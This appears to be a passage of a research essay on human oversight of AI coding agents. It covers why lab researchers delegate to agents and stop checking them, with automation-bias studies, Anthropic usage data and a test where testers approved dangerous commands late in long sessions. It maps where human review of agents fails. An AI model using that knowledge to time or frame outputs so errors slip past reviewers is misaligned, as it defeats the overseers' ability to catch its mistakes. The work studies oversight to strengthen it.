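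*Pacing the Frontier* says society "may need the option to buy time" and asks the US government to help develop tools that would provide that option. It does not ask anyone to slow down immediately, so someone who thinks the current pace is fine could sign it, as long as they accept that the pace may not always be fine.

Several signatories are among the people doing most to automate research. One of them, Boris Cherny, created Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Bodkin and colleagues report that his published guide to adopting AI places Anthropic on the third step and "pushing toward 4". At the fourth step, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and people monitor hundreds or thousands of them by looking only at exceptions. Another signatory, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, had told the conference in Seoul earlier that month that researchers would soon spend as much on Codex,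 OpenAI's coding agent, as the company spends on hiring researchers. Pachocki and Clark, who also signed, later helped write *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The title refers to the possibility that AI systems will improve their successors faster and faster.

This need not be hypocrisy. A lab that slows down alone falls behind, so Chen can consistently want a limit that applies to everyone and keep using agents until there is one, just as someone can vote for a congestion charge and drive to work the next morning. The same reasoning applies to a junior researcher, whose refusal to use agents would seriously harm her career and barely change the pace of AI.

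Some signatories seem more personally torn. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big training improvements were easier to find and now "kind of" wishes they were harder. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, opposes stopping AI development and expects "a thousand beautiful futures", but signed because coordination could reduce the chance of disaster.

A signature is therefore weak evidence that someone dislikes automated AI research, and the absence of one is even weaker evidence of what someone thinks. Zvi quotes an estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed. These percentages are based on total staff numbers from LinkedIn, which presumably include many lawyers and salespeople. Anthropic's chief executive also signed, which probably made it easier for its employees to sign.

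Heavy use of agents is weak evidence of approval for a similar reason. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of researchers who approve of automated AI research use agents heavily, and that 85% of those who disapprove do too, because they have the same deadlines and competitors. If we start with a 50% chance that a researcher approves, learning that she is a heavy user raises that chance to only about 53%. By November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Where that is the average, heavy use may just be part of the job. When OpenAI published figures on its heavy use of agents in September, it also admitted, in a passage Fortune quoted, that it didn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

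A survey could separate these attitudes by including two questions: whether respondents would give up their agents if everyone else kept theirs, and whether they would support a limit on automated research that applied to every lab. Someone who answers no to the first and yes to the second is using agents at least partly because others do. Further questions about how respondents slept that week and how many tasks they had waiting could show whether tired or overloaded people want more automation for themselves, for the whole field, or for neither. No published survey of lab staff appears to have included all of these questions.

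## Why do people delegate work to AI, and how much of it is overload?

The most detailed evidence on why lab staff delegate comes from Anthropic's study of its own employees, conducted in August 2025 and published that December. The company surveyed and interviewed staff and analysed 200,000 Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, and thought it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%.

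### What Anthropic's staff delegate

Most of the reasons people gave for delegating concerned the task rather than their own workload or fatigue. They handed over work that was dull, self-contained or easy to check, as well as throwaway code and simple problems in areas they knew little about. They kept high-level design and decisions that depended on taste or on knowing how the company worked. One person rarely used Claude for tasks that would take less than ten minutes. Another found that explaining a team's code to it could be more effort than doing the job by hand.

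Claude also helped people get started. One employee found it easier to open a conversation with Claude when "feeling a lot of resistance" to a task, and was least likely to delegate exciting work. This is about the closest the published remarks come to mentioning tiredness. Being tired probably increases resistance, but people also put off dull work when they are well rested.

On average, respondents said they would not have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. Anthropic gives no matching figure for work done without Claude, so we can't tell whether engineers are more likely to delegate tasks they dislike. The 44% would suggest this only if they disliked a smaller share of their work overall, such as 20%.

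More than half of the heavy Claude users in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work, the lowest band offered. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all, and others to mean light checking. Claude session records suggest that people were stepping in less, though. The average number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 in February to 4.1 in August, while the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2. Intervention rates like these don't measure how closely people checked Claude's work.

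Anthropic got 68 of its responses by posting the survey in Slack channels and the other 64 by messaging 207 people directly. People with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to reply, and the most overloaded people may have been the least likely to, so the sample may underrepresent them. The answers were not anonymous, so some employees may have been more positive about their employer's product than they felt. They were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which were much weaker than the models of late 2026, so the 0–20% figure is out of date.

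The published results include no measure of workload, working hours or tiredness. Time pressure comes up only indirectly. One engineer who built a complex interface with Claude said that doing it alone would have been impossible, "definitely not on time". Respondents also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise, including documentation, testing and small repairs that people usually put off. Staff may have postponed those repairs because they had too much to do, or just because the repairs weren't worth an engineer's time.

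### Avoiding effort with time to spare

People would probably delegate some mental work even if they had nothing else to do. In *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) asked 43 people to choose 500 times between two decks of cards on a screen. Each card showed a number, and participants had to say whether it was less than five if it was blue, or whether it was even if it was purple. The colour usually stayed the same from card to card in one deck but changed 90% of the time in the other, so people choosing the second deck had to keep switching between the two questions.

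Nobody told the participants about this difference, but they chose the easier deck 68% of the time, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the harder one. They weren't trying to leave early, because they believed the session would last an hour whatever they did. Fear of mistakes doesn't explain the preference either, because the 14 people who had a higher error rate on the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time. The 12 people who said they had never noticed any difference between the decks chose the easier one 71% of the time.

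The result held up in a much larger sample in *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, where about 800 people did a similar task and chose the easier option 65% of the time. Those with higher IQ scores avoided effort slightly more, so there is no reason to expect AI researchers to be an exception. The dislike of mental effort can be strong. In *Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain*, participants accepted very painful heat about 28% of the time to avoid a hard memory task.

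None of this shows that overload makes people avoid effort more. In one of Kool and colleagues' later experiments, with 19 people, those who slowed down more when switching tasks also tended to avoid switching more (a correlation of 0.54). This suggests that if fatigue makes switching harder, tired people should avoid it more too, but the experimenters didn't compare tired people with rested ones.

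Findings from card games are also hard to apply to research. *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models* notes that participants earned nothing more by choosing the harder deck and had no goal that extra effort would help them reach. A researcher, by contrast, may dislike spending two hours looking for leaked test questions but still decide it is worth it because it may save her lab a month.

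### Offloading as a habit

Delegating to an agent resembles what psychologists call cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task, such as setting a phone reminder instead of trying to remember an appointment. In their account, whether people offload depends partly on what they believe about their own abilities. Someone who thinks she has a bad memory will set more reminders, even if her memory is good.

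Later experiments support this and are some of the best evidence that overload could increase delegation. According to the summary in *Children Show More Selective Cognitive Offloading*, adults offload more when a task is more demanding, and they act on how hard they think it is, even when they are wrong. By analogy, a researcher who feels overwhelmed might delegate more even if her task list is no longer than usual. But the demand in these experiments usually comes from the task itself, which is different from the demand of having eight projects. An AI agent is also a riskier aid than a phone reminder because it may return a wrong answer.

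People can also keep offloading work after the original reason has passed. *Get the unbalance right* reports that people tend to offload more than they need to, and that they offload more if they could do so earlier in the experiment. A researcher who starts delegating her data analysis in the rush before a release may therefore continue afterwards.

Loss of skill could strengthen the habit of delegating. In *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, Dolan (2026) describes a review in which Risko and others argue that people who offload work instead of practicing it almost certainly harm the skill involved. Some of Anthropic's staff worried about this, and at least one occasionally did a task without Claude to stay sharp. A researcher who is out of practice would take longer to do an analysis herself, so delegating it would save her more time even when her workload is light.

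### Delegating to avoid blame

People also delegate because they don't want to be responsible for a bad outcome. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* describes experiments on this that Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham published in 2016. In one, participants imagined booking a hotel for a business trip and could leave the choice to an office manager. They were more likely to do so when the room was for their boss than when it was for themselves, especially if all the hotels were unappealing. Across several kinds of decision, people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when choosing for someone else as when choosing for themselves.

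Fear of blame was part of the reason, since people delegated more when the boss would know who had chosen. But they delegated more for the boss than for themselves even when the boss would never find out. The World Economic Forum's *With great power, comes great responsibility* (2016) attributes this to the psychological burden of making a decision that could hurt others. In eight related experiments, Steffel and Williams's *Delegating Decisions* found that people delegated difficult choices regardless of the other person's expertise, because they wanted to avoid the regret of choosing wrongly themselves.

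People like to pass on decisions like the Friday recommendation about training data, which is difficult and would hurt colleagues if it were wrong. However, the participants avoided delegating when they would still be officially responsible, and they avoided delegating to people below them, whom they didn't expect to take the blame. An agent is more like a junior assistant than an office manager, and the researcher who signs off is still responsible. If lab staff behave like the people booking hotels, a wish to avoid blame should make them less willing to use agents.

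This could change if colleagues began to accept "the agent missed it" as an excuse. Delegation would then give researchers some protection from blame, but they would lose it by checking carefully, because a researcher who has read the code can't claim she didn't know. This is speculation, since the hotel experiments involved human delegates.

### How pressure can reduce checking without any bias

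Dislike of effort and fear of blame aren't needed to explain why busy people delegate more and check less. Suppose a researcher can do an analysis by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it and accept the result unread. Her costs are:

- by hand: vh
- delegating with a check: v(s + c) + p(1 − d)L
- delegating without a check: vs + pL

As before, v is the value of an hour, p the chance of an error and L the loss from missing it. The analysis would take h hours by hand, while specifying it for the agent takes s hours and checking it takes c. A check catches a share d of errors (called q in the Friday example). The formulas assume that her own work contains no errors and that fixing a mistake she catches takes no time.

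With the invented values h = 10, s = 1, c = 4, p = 0.1, d = 0.8 and L = 100, doing the work by hand costs 10v, delegating with a check costs 5v + 2, and delegating without a check costs v + 10.

| Value of an hour (v) | By hand | Delegate and check | Delegate without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | 30 | 17 | 13 |

Doing it by hand is best when v is below 0.4. From 0.4 to 2, she should delegate and check. Above 2, she should delegate without checking, because the four hours she would spend checking are worth more to her than the average loss of 8 that checking prevents (0.1 × 0.8 × 100). So as the pressure on her rises, she first starts delegating and then stops checking.

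Competition between labs can create the pressure by making a lost day matter more, but agents can add to it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company were working about six hours for every hour that employees worked. If several agents are waiting for instructions, an hour spent checking one of them holds up the others.

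A choice that is sensible for the researcher can still be bad for everyone else. Suppose the loss of 100 is only her own share, and a missed error causes a total loss of 300 once the harm to colleagues and users is included. The combined loss for everyone is then 5v + 6 if she delegates with a check and v + 30 if she delegates without one, so checking is worthwhile until v reaches 6. She stops checking at 2, so between 2 and 6 she skips checks that she should make. At v = 3, skipping the check reduces her own loss by 4 and increases other people's by 16. The higher loss from errors also means that she should do the work herself until v reaches 1.2, but she starts delegating at 0.4.

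Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, prove more general versions of these results. Workers in their model also choose between manual work, delegation with checking and delegation without it, and small differences in how well they spot errors can produce abrupt changes in what they choose. Under a tight limit on time or attention, some workers switch from doing the task by hand to delegating without a check, because they no longer have time for the manual work and are too poor at finding errors for a check to be worth the effort. This is very close to the claim about overload, although it is a theorem about hypothetical workers.

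Huang and colleagues used records of clinicians reading chest X-rays to illustrate how their quantities relate to real data. Working alone, one clinician got every diagnosis right in 44.7% of 38 cases. With an AI system's output to consult, the clinician took about a third less time and got every diagnosis right in 39.5% of cases. The figure for the AI system alone was 36.8%. This is one person and few cases, but it shows how someone can save time on each case while doing slightly worse work.

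Experiments also provide evidence that people take the effort of checking into account. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which a total of 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's explanation was easier to check or when a correct answer earned them more money. In the terms used here, they checked more when c fell or L rose. The studies didn't vary how much other work people had, so they didn't test the effect of v. Some failures to check probably result from bias rather than calculation, and experiments on automation bias examine those.

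### Where the calculation could mislead

The calculation holds L fixed while v rises, which makes sense if a missed error costs money or harms users. But if the error mainly takes up the lab's working hours, those hours may be just as scarce as the ones saved by skipping the check. Suppose everyone is permanently three times as busy. The 100 hours needed to repair the damage are then worth three times as much, so all three costs triple and delegating with a check is still the cheapest option. On this view, a temporary rush gives people a reason to skip checks, because they can fix the mistakes later when they are less busy. Permanent overload gives them a reason only if somebody else will have to fix the mistakes.

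The assumption that work done by hand is free of error also matters a lot. If the researcher makes an uncaught mistake in 2% of her own analyses, the cost by hand becomes 10v + 2, and delegating with a check costs less no matter how quiet her week is. Some of the delegation that looks like a response to overload may therefore be what a sensible person would do at any workload.

She also has to guess p and d. She might check the results by plotting them and seeing whether they look sensible, but *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites conflicting findings on inspecting data by eye. Some studies describe it as a successful check and others as a source of overconfidence. If her four-hour check would catch only 30% of errors, it would prevent an average loss of 3 and stop being worthwhile once v passed 0.75.

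### Other reasons to delegate more

Better models are probably the main reason delegation has grown. The share of daily work in which Anthropic's staff used Claude roughly doubled in a year, and their workload probably did not grow fast enough to explain this. Design and planning also rose from 1% of Claude Code use in February 2025 to almost 10% in August, and people described trusting Claude with harder work as they saw it succeed. One engineer compared this to using Google Maps at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute.

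Wilmers and colleagues followed the same Anthropic employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Because the study compared each person with themselves, the rise can't be explained by the tools attracting people who were already more productive. Workload could still explain it, because someone may try a new tool just when a big project arrives, and the project would also raise output.

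A better agent can produce the same pattern as overload. If the chance of an error in the earlier invented figures falls from 10% to 2%, delegating with a check comes to 5v + 0.4, and delegating without one comes to v + 2. In an ordinary week, with v = 1, the researcher used to delegate and check, but now she should delegate without checking, because the total is 3 instead of 5.4. A lab that saw its staff delegating more and checking less couldn't tell from this alone whether they had become busier or the agents had improved.

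Ambition is harder to separate from overload. One researcher in the staff study ran many copies of Claude at once to try different approaches to a problem, and compared this to having "a million horses" instead of one faster car. The team that does the first stage of Claude's training used Claude Code mostly to build new features, and much of that work was running extra experiments. These people were adding to their list of projects rather than clearing it. But a backlog of exciting ideas raises v just as overload does. Taking away half of a researcher's projects would show the difference, because an ambitious researcher would soon replace them.

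Some people delegate out of curiosity. One Anthropic employee nearly always let Claude make the first attempt at a coding problem. Curiosity might explain a burst of use when a new model comes out, but it seems unlikely to keep people using a tool for more than half of their work.

Managers' expectations could matter more than overload. *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on 66 interviews by the company's economists about 58 businesses that use Claude, and distinguishes automation imposed from the top from experiments that staff began themselves. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*, reported Anthropic's warning that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched. Workers who feel watched have a reason to use agents even when they aren't busy. These businesses were Anthropic's customers, not rival labs, but a lab that sells agents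 can hardly be neutral about whether its own staff use them.

Fear for their careers could lead researchers to delegate more work to AI or less. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), the Claude users who reported the largest speedups were more worried about losing their jobs. Worried people may try harder to master the tools, or seeing Claude do a day's work in an hour may worry them. Researchers who fear for their careers might also keep certain tasks to themselves so that they remain hard to replace.

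The evidence here doesn't show what percentage of delegation is due to overload. Overload probably explains little of the growth since 2024, which better models explain well. It more plausibly explains why the same person, using the same agent, would delegate more in the week before a release, and especially why she might not read the agent's output.

### Data that could separate the explanations

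The explanations predict different things about when people delegate. The table assumes that the type of task stays the same.

| Main reason for delegating | Workload falls, same agent | Better agent, same workload |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Delegation falls and checking rises | Little change |
| Better models | Little change | Delegation rises |
| Ambition | Delegation continues, on new projects | Delegation rises, on new projects |
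| Curiosity | Delegation may rise, as people have time to play | A burst of use that fades |
| Managers' expectations | Little change unless the expectations change | Delegation rises if managers ask for it |
| Career fear | Little change while the fear lasts | Depends on whether people respond by using the agent or avoiding it |

People will have several of these reasons at once, so the aim would be to estimate how much each contributes. A lab that compared how much people delegate in busy and quiet weeks would have to use the same version of the agent throughout, or it could mistake the effect of a better model for the effect of workload.

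Some of the tools needed to study whether overload drives delegation already exist. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sampled Claude use often enough to show hourly patterns, so a lab could in principle see whether delegation rises late at night or near a deadline. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies and analysed the resulting data, which they received only in aggregate. Aggregate data can't show how one person's use differs between busy and quiet weeks. A study of overload would need individual records from lab staff who had agreed to take part.

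Comparing busy weeks with quiet ones would understate the effect of overload if people keep delegating out of habit after a rush. A lab could avoid this problem by asking for volunteers and giving a randomly chosen half of them one fewer project for a month. If overload matters, the people with fewer projects should do more of the work themselves or check agents' results more carefully than the others. If they use the free time to start more agents, ambition is the better explanation.

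Asking people why they delegated would be easier but much less reliable. The twelve people who noticed no difference between Kool's decks could not have said that they were avoiding effort, and a tired researcher who hands an analysis to an agent may believe she does so because the agent is good at it.

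## What do experiments on automation bias and complacency show?

A researcher might skip a check because it isn't worth her time, or because the agent is so often right that she has stopped paying attention. Psychologists have studied the second possibility since the early 1990s, mostly with simulated aircraft and control rooms. They typically give people an automated aid that works well, make it fail without warning and count how many notice.

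### Missed failures and bad advice

In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer and manage fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Participants had to step in whenever the system failed to correct a fault. For some, the system's reliability stayed constant, while for others it alternated between high and low. Those with the constant system missed many more of its failures. When people had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the failures. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them because they were busy with other tasks. A researcher who has several AI agents' results to review on the same day is in much the same position.

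Aviation Today described a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which eighty students flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer that prompted them when they needed to act. The experimenters told everyone that the instruments were 100% reliable, and told the aided group that the computer was very reliable but could be wrong. When the instruments showed a problem and the computer gave no prompt, the aided students made omission errors, failing to respond about 41% of the time. Students without the computer missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also made commission errors, taking actions that the computer prompted but the instruments contradicted about 65% of the time.

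The unaided group's performance shows that the events were easy to spot, so the aid itself must have caused most of the misses. But the aid also improved overall accuracy, which was about 89% with it and 84% without it, according to *Automation*, a report that appears to describe the same experiment. The aid was right 88% of the time, so the students who had it were almost exactly as accurate as it was, as one would expect if they mostly followed its prompts.

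*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the effects of an aid giving wrong advice and giving none in a simulated process-control task. One group worked without an aid. The others had an aid that gave correct diagnoses for several trials and then unexpectedly either gave a wrong one or disappeared. People whose aid disappeared took longer and became somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

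An agent that crashes overnight is like the aid that disappeared, because the researcher knows she has no result and can run the comparison herself. An agent that reports a false two-point gain is like the aid that was wrong. If the agent never checked for leaked test questions, the researcher may not realise that this information is missing, because the report looks complete. That probably makes the omission more dangerous than an aid that visibly stops working.

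### How people can look without seeing

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* explains both complacency and automation bias mainly in terms of attention. Someone who steers by hand while monitoring a reliable automated system steers worse as soon as they look away, but checking the automation almost never reveals a problem. They gradually give more attention to the steering and less to the automation. This works well until the automation fails while they aren't watching it.

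Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. They also concluded that automation bias can affect teams and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Expertise helps a person understand a strange reading, but it doesn't give them a reason to look at it. An expert may even look less often, having learned from experience where problems usually occur.

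Professional pilots made a similar error in a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. While preparing the pilots, the experimenters reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. Aviation Today reported that nearly all of them still shut down an engine in response to a false fire message. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running if there were no other signs.

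The pilots may not have looked at the other indicators, or they may have looked without taking in what they showed. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, designed two experiments that could distinguish between these possibilities. In the first, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a fault occurred, they had to diagnose it and order the right repair, while recording carbon dioxide levels every minute and clicking an icon whenever it appeared. Three-quarters of them had an aid that diagnosed each fault. The experimenters warned these students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses before ordering repairs.

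Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the experimenters knew which ones each student had opened. They had also worked out which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis, usually between two and four. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, whereas only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault.

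Seven of those 18 had not opened all the necessary readings. The other 11 had opened every one, and the readings plainly contradicted the aid. The students who caught the error spent noticeably longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right, while those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace.

In the second experiment, the simulation stopped right after each of 88 students had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and the students were asked what they had seen. Eleven accepted it, five of them after opening all the necessary readings. Four of those five couldn't correctly recall the readings. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the diagnosis implied, although their screens had shown a much lower flow. Among the 77 students who caught the error, only four had trouble remembering what they had checked.

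Five people are too few to show how common this is, but together with the 11 in the first experiment, they are fairly good evidence that a person can go through every step of a check without checking anything. This is a problem for any lab that measures scrutiny by whether a reviewer opened the file. Our researcher could scroll through the agent's code on Friday, see the line that sets the number of training steps for each model, and remember the two numbers as equal because she expected them to be.

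### What a long run of correct results does

Part of the effect of a good record is just learning. Suppose the researcher gets a new agent and has no idea how reliable it is, so she treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If she then verifies n results and all of them are correct, the chance that the next one is wrong is

1 / (n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next result is wrong is 1 / (n + 2) after n correct results, which is 10% after 8 and 2% after 48. In the quiet-week version of the Friday decision, a check takes two hours and catches 70% of errors, and a missed error wastes 40 hours. Checking therefore saves time on average as long as 28 / (n + 2) is greater than 2. It breaks even after 12 correct results, and after that she should sign off without a full check.

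This leaves out that checking also shows her whether the agent is still reliable. If she stops completely, she won't notice when the agent gets worse or when she starts giving it harder work. So she should check less often as the record grows, but not stop.

The formula also assumes that she knows the earlier results were correct. Suppose the agent is wrong 10% of the time and she only glances at its work, which catches one error in five. Over 12 results, there is a 72% chance that at least one is wrong, but a 78% chance that she notices no errors. If she notices none, she will probably remember 12 successes. Checking less carefully therefore makes the agent's record look better to her, which gives her less reason to check.

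People who are nearly sure that a result is correct tend to read the evidence quickly, as Manzey's students did, which makes them more likely to miss a detail that doesn't fit. A long run of correct results can therefore reduce both how often they check and how much they notice when they do.

In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, students saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the critical failure. Among those who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 followed the wrong advice after 5 correct diagnoses and 3 of 22 after 20. The experimenters had expected more students to follow it after 20, but the difference went the other way and was not statistically significant. Five correct diagnoses may be enough to produce most of the effect of repeated success, or a single afternoon may be too short to show the rest.

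Seeing the aid fail made a much clearer difference. Only 2 of the 44 students who had seen an earlier failure followed the wrong advice, compared with 9 of the 44 who hadn't. Trust in the aid took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from one early failure. Even then, people who had seen the failure kept opening about 97% of the necessary readings, while the others opened 92%. This seems to conflict with the conclusion that training can't prevent automation bias. Everyone in the experiment had been told that the aid could be wrong, but only half had seen it fail, so the most likely explanation is that a warning and a failure have different effects.

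### When is checking less a mistake?

Missing an error does not by itself show that someone was complacent. Given the Friday figures, a researcher whose agent is wrong only 1% of the time is right not to check its work, even though she will then miss nearly every error it makes.

To show bias, a study has to establish how often the system is wrong, how much time and effort a check takes, and what happens if an error gets through, and then show that people check less than those figures warrant. The evidence participants had about the system's reliability also matters. If an aid gives only correct advice until the experimenter makes it fail, participants may reasonably conclude that it rarely fails. Most of the classic experiments don't assign explicit values to the effort of checking or the harm from errors, so they can't show exactly how much checking would have been right.

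Manzey and colleagues came closer to establishing how much checking is worthwhile by working out which readings a full check required. Over three 40-minute blocks, the students in their experiment increasingly ignored readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening more than 90% of the necessary ones. They completed about 98% of a simple check and 91% of a complex one that also required them to intervene in the system, so they cut back somewhat where checking took more effort. This is roughly what would be expected if they weighed the effort of checking against its benefit. However, a reading needed to confirm a diagnosis is not necessarily worth opening.

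The clearest evidence of bias comes from the students who opened all the readings and still followed the aid. They had already spent most of the time that a check takes, and reading the numbers properly would have taken a few more seconds. It is hard to see why someone making a reasonable choice to save time or effort would open the readings and then not read them.

The pilots are good evidence too, because we can compare what they did with what they said they should have done, without having to work out the ideal amount of checking. They thought the message was not enough to justify shutting down an engine, but they shut one down anyway. A lab could ask its researchers what they think a proper review of a training-data comparison involves, and later see whether they did it.

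The flight-simulator students would have been more accurate following the aid blindly than ignoring it. They could have done better still by using the aid and also checking the gauges, since unaided students caught 97% of the events that the aid missed. But checking the gauges would have taken attention from their other tasks, and nobody measured the effect of that.

### People supervising coding agents

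The experiment closest to an AI researcher's job is *Looks Fine to Me*, by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026). They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. On the remaining two, it contained an error but passed the checks. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

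Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the error, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. This is some evidence against the idea that they had sensibly decided to take a risk, because a person who knowingly skips a check should be less sure that the code is right.

In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the compulsory checks, but in 23 of those it was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

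In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could have revealed the error, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. This resembles the students who opened the readings and learned nothing from them, although some of the programmers may not have understood the output. Those who fixed an error spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who didn't (10.8 minutes against 5.8). They also spent a larger share of that time not typing, presumably reading or thinking.

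Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Experts therefore also leave errors unfixed, but a lab researcher would probably do better than the average participant.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one where the checks had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when they had done one task with correct code in between. If this holds up, a single success is enough to undo the effect of a failure, which is far quicker than in the life-support experiment. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and overall, participants did no better on hidden errors after a visible failure than before one. Success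 also depended heavily on how hard the error was to spot, ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

The experiment has no group that wrote or reviewed the code without an agent, so it can't show that the agent caused people to miss the errors. They might have missed as many in a colleague's code. The stakes were also low, and one participant admitted to trying less hard because of that. The study is stronger evidence that reviewers can't tell when they have missed an error than that agents make them careless.

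Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports results from a much larger group. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the company's coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

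That drop is consistent with people ceasing to read requests after a long run of harmless ones. Tiredness could also explain it, as could differences between testers, because someone who approves everything quickly will get through more requests. The testers had little to lose because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check, so it had a reason to emphasise how badly people did.

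In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, but most requests are probably safe, so this is little evidence of how carefully people review them. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they evidently do push back when a decision seems worth making. However, they may reject a plan only because they wanted something different, not because they found a mistake.

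### How supervision changes with experience

People change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without asking for permission in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between a person's message and the point where Claude stops.)

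Anthropic thinks experienced users have stopped approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and would be a sensible way to use a fairly reliable agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, described the same rise in interruptions as slight.

Most interruptions don't prove that users are watching Claude closely, although many experienced users may be. Claude classified about 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical information or a correction, and 17% as responses to Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from people who already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the 32% applied equally to new and experienced users, new users would interrupt to supply corrections or missing information in 1.6% of turns, and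 experienced users in 2.9%.

More difficult work doesn't seem to attract much more human attention. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* reported that on complex tasks, compared with simple ones, people interrupt Claude only slightly more often, while Claude stops to ask them something about twice as often. In data from businesses that build their own tools on Claude, human involvement was visible for 87% of actions in the simplest tasks and 67% in highly complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each one is less practical, and some companies may review the finished work where Anthropic can't see it.

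Anthropic found that when its own staff used Claude, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Fewer interventions are reasonable if the agent needs less help, but these counts, like the earlier ones, don't measure how carefully people checked.

### How far do the findings carry over to research?

In the life-support experiments, a fault set off an alarm, so the students knew something had gone wrong and only had to work out whether the aid had identified the fault correctly. On Friday, the researcher has a positive result, no alarm, and no particular reason to suspect a problem, so she first has to consider that there might be one. In that respect she is more like the people in the 1993 experiment, who had to notice faults on the gauges for themselves.

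The life-support students also found out quickly when they were wrong, because a warning light stayed red after an incorrect repair. A lab that trains a large model on a flawed data mixture may not find out for months, and may never trace a disappointing score back to the mixture. This could matter a lot, because seeing the aid fail was the best protection in the life-support experiments. Researchers don't get that protection if nobody discovers their agent's mistakes, and they may trust the agent more after each one.

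The flight-simulator students also had gauges they knew were completely reliable, while the researcher has a chart, a summary and some code, all produced by the agent she is supposed to check. If the agent has misinterpreted the comparison, the chart will probably contain the same error. A well-written explanation may also persuade her that a bad result is good. But the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation was easy to verify, so the effect of an explanation depends on whether it gives her something she can test or just makes the result sound reasonable.

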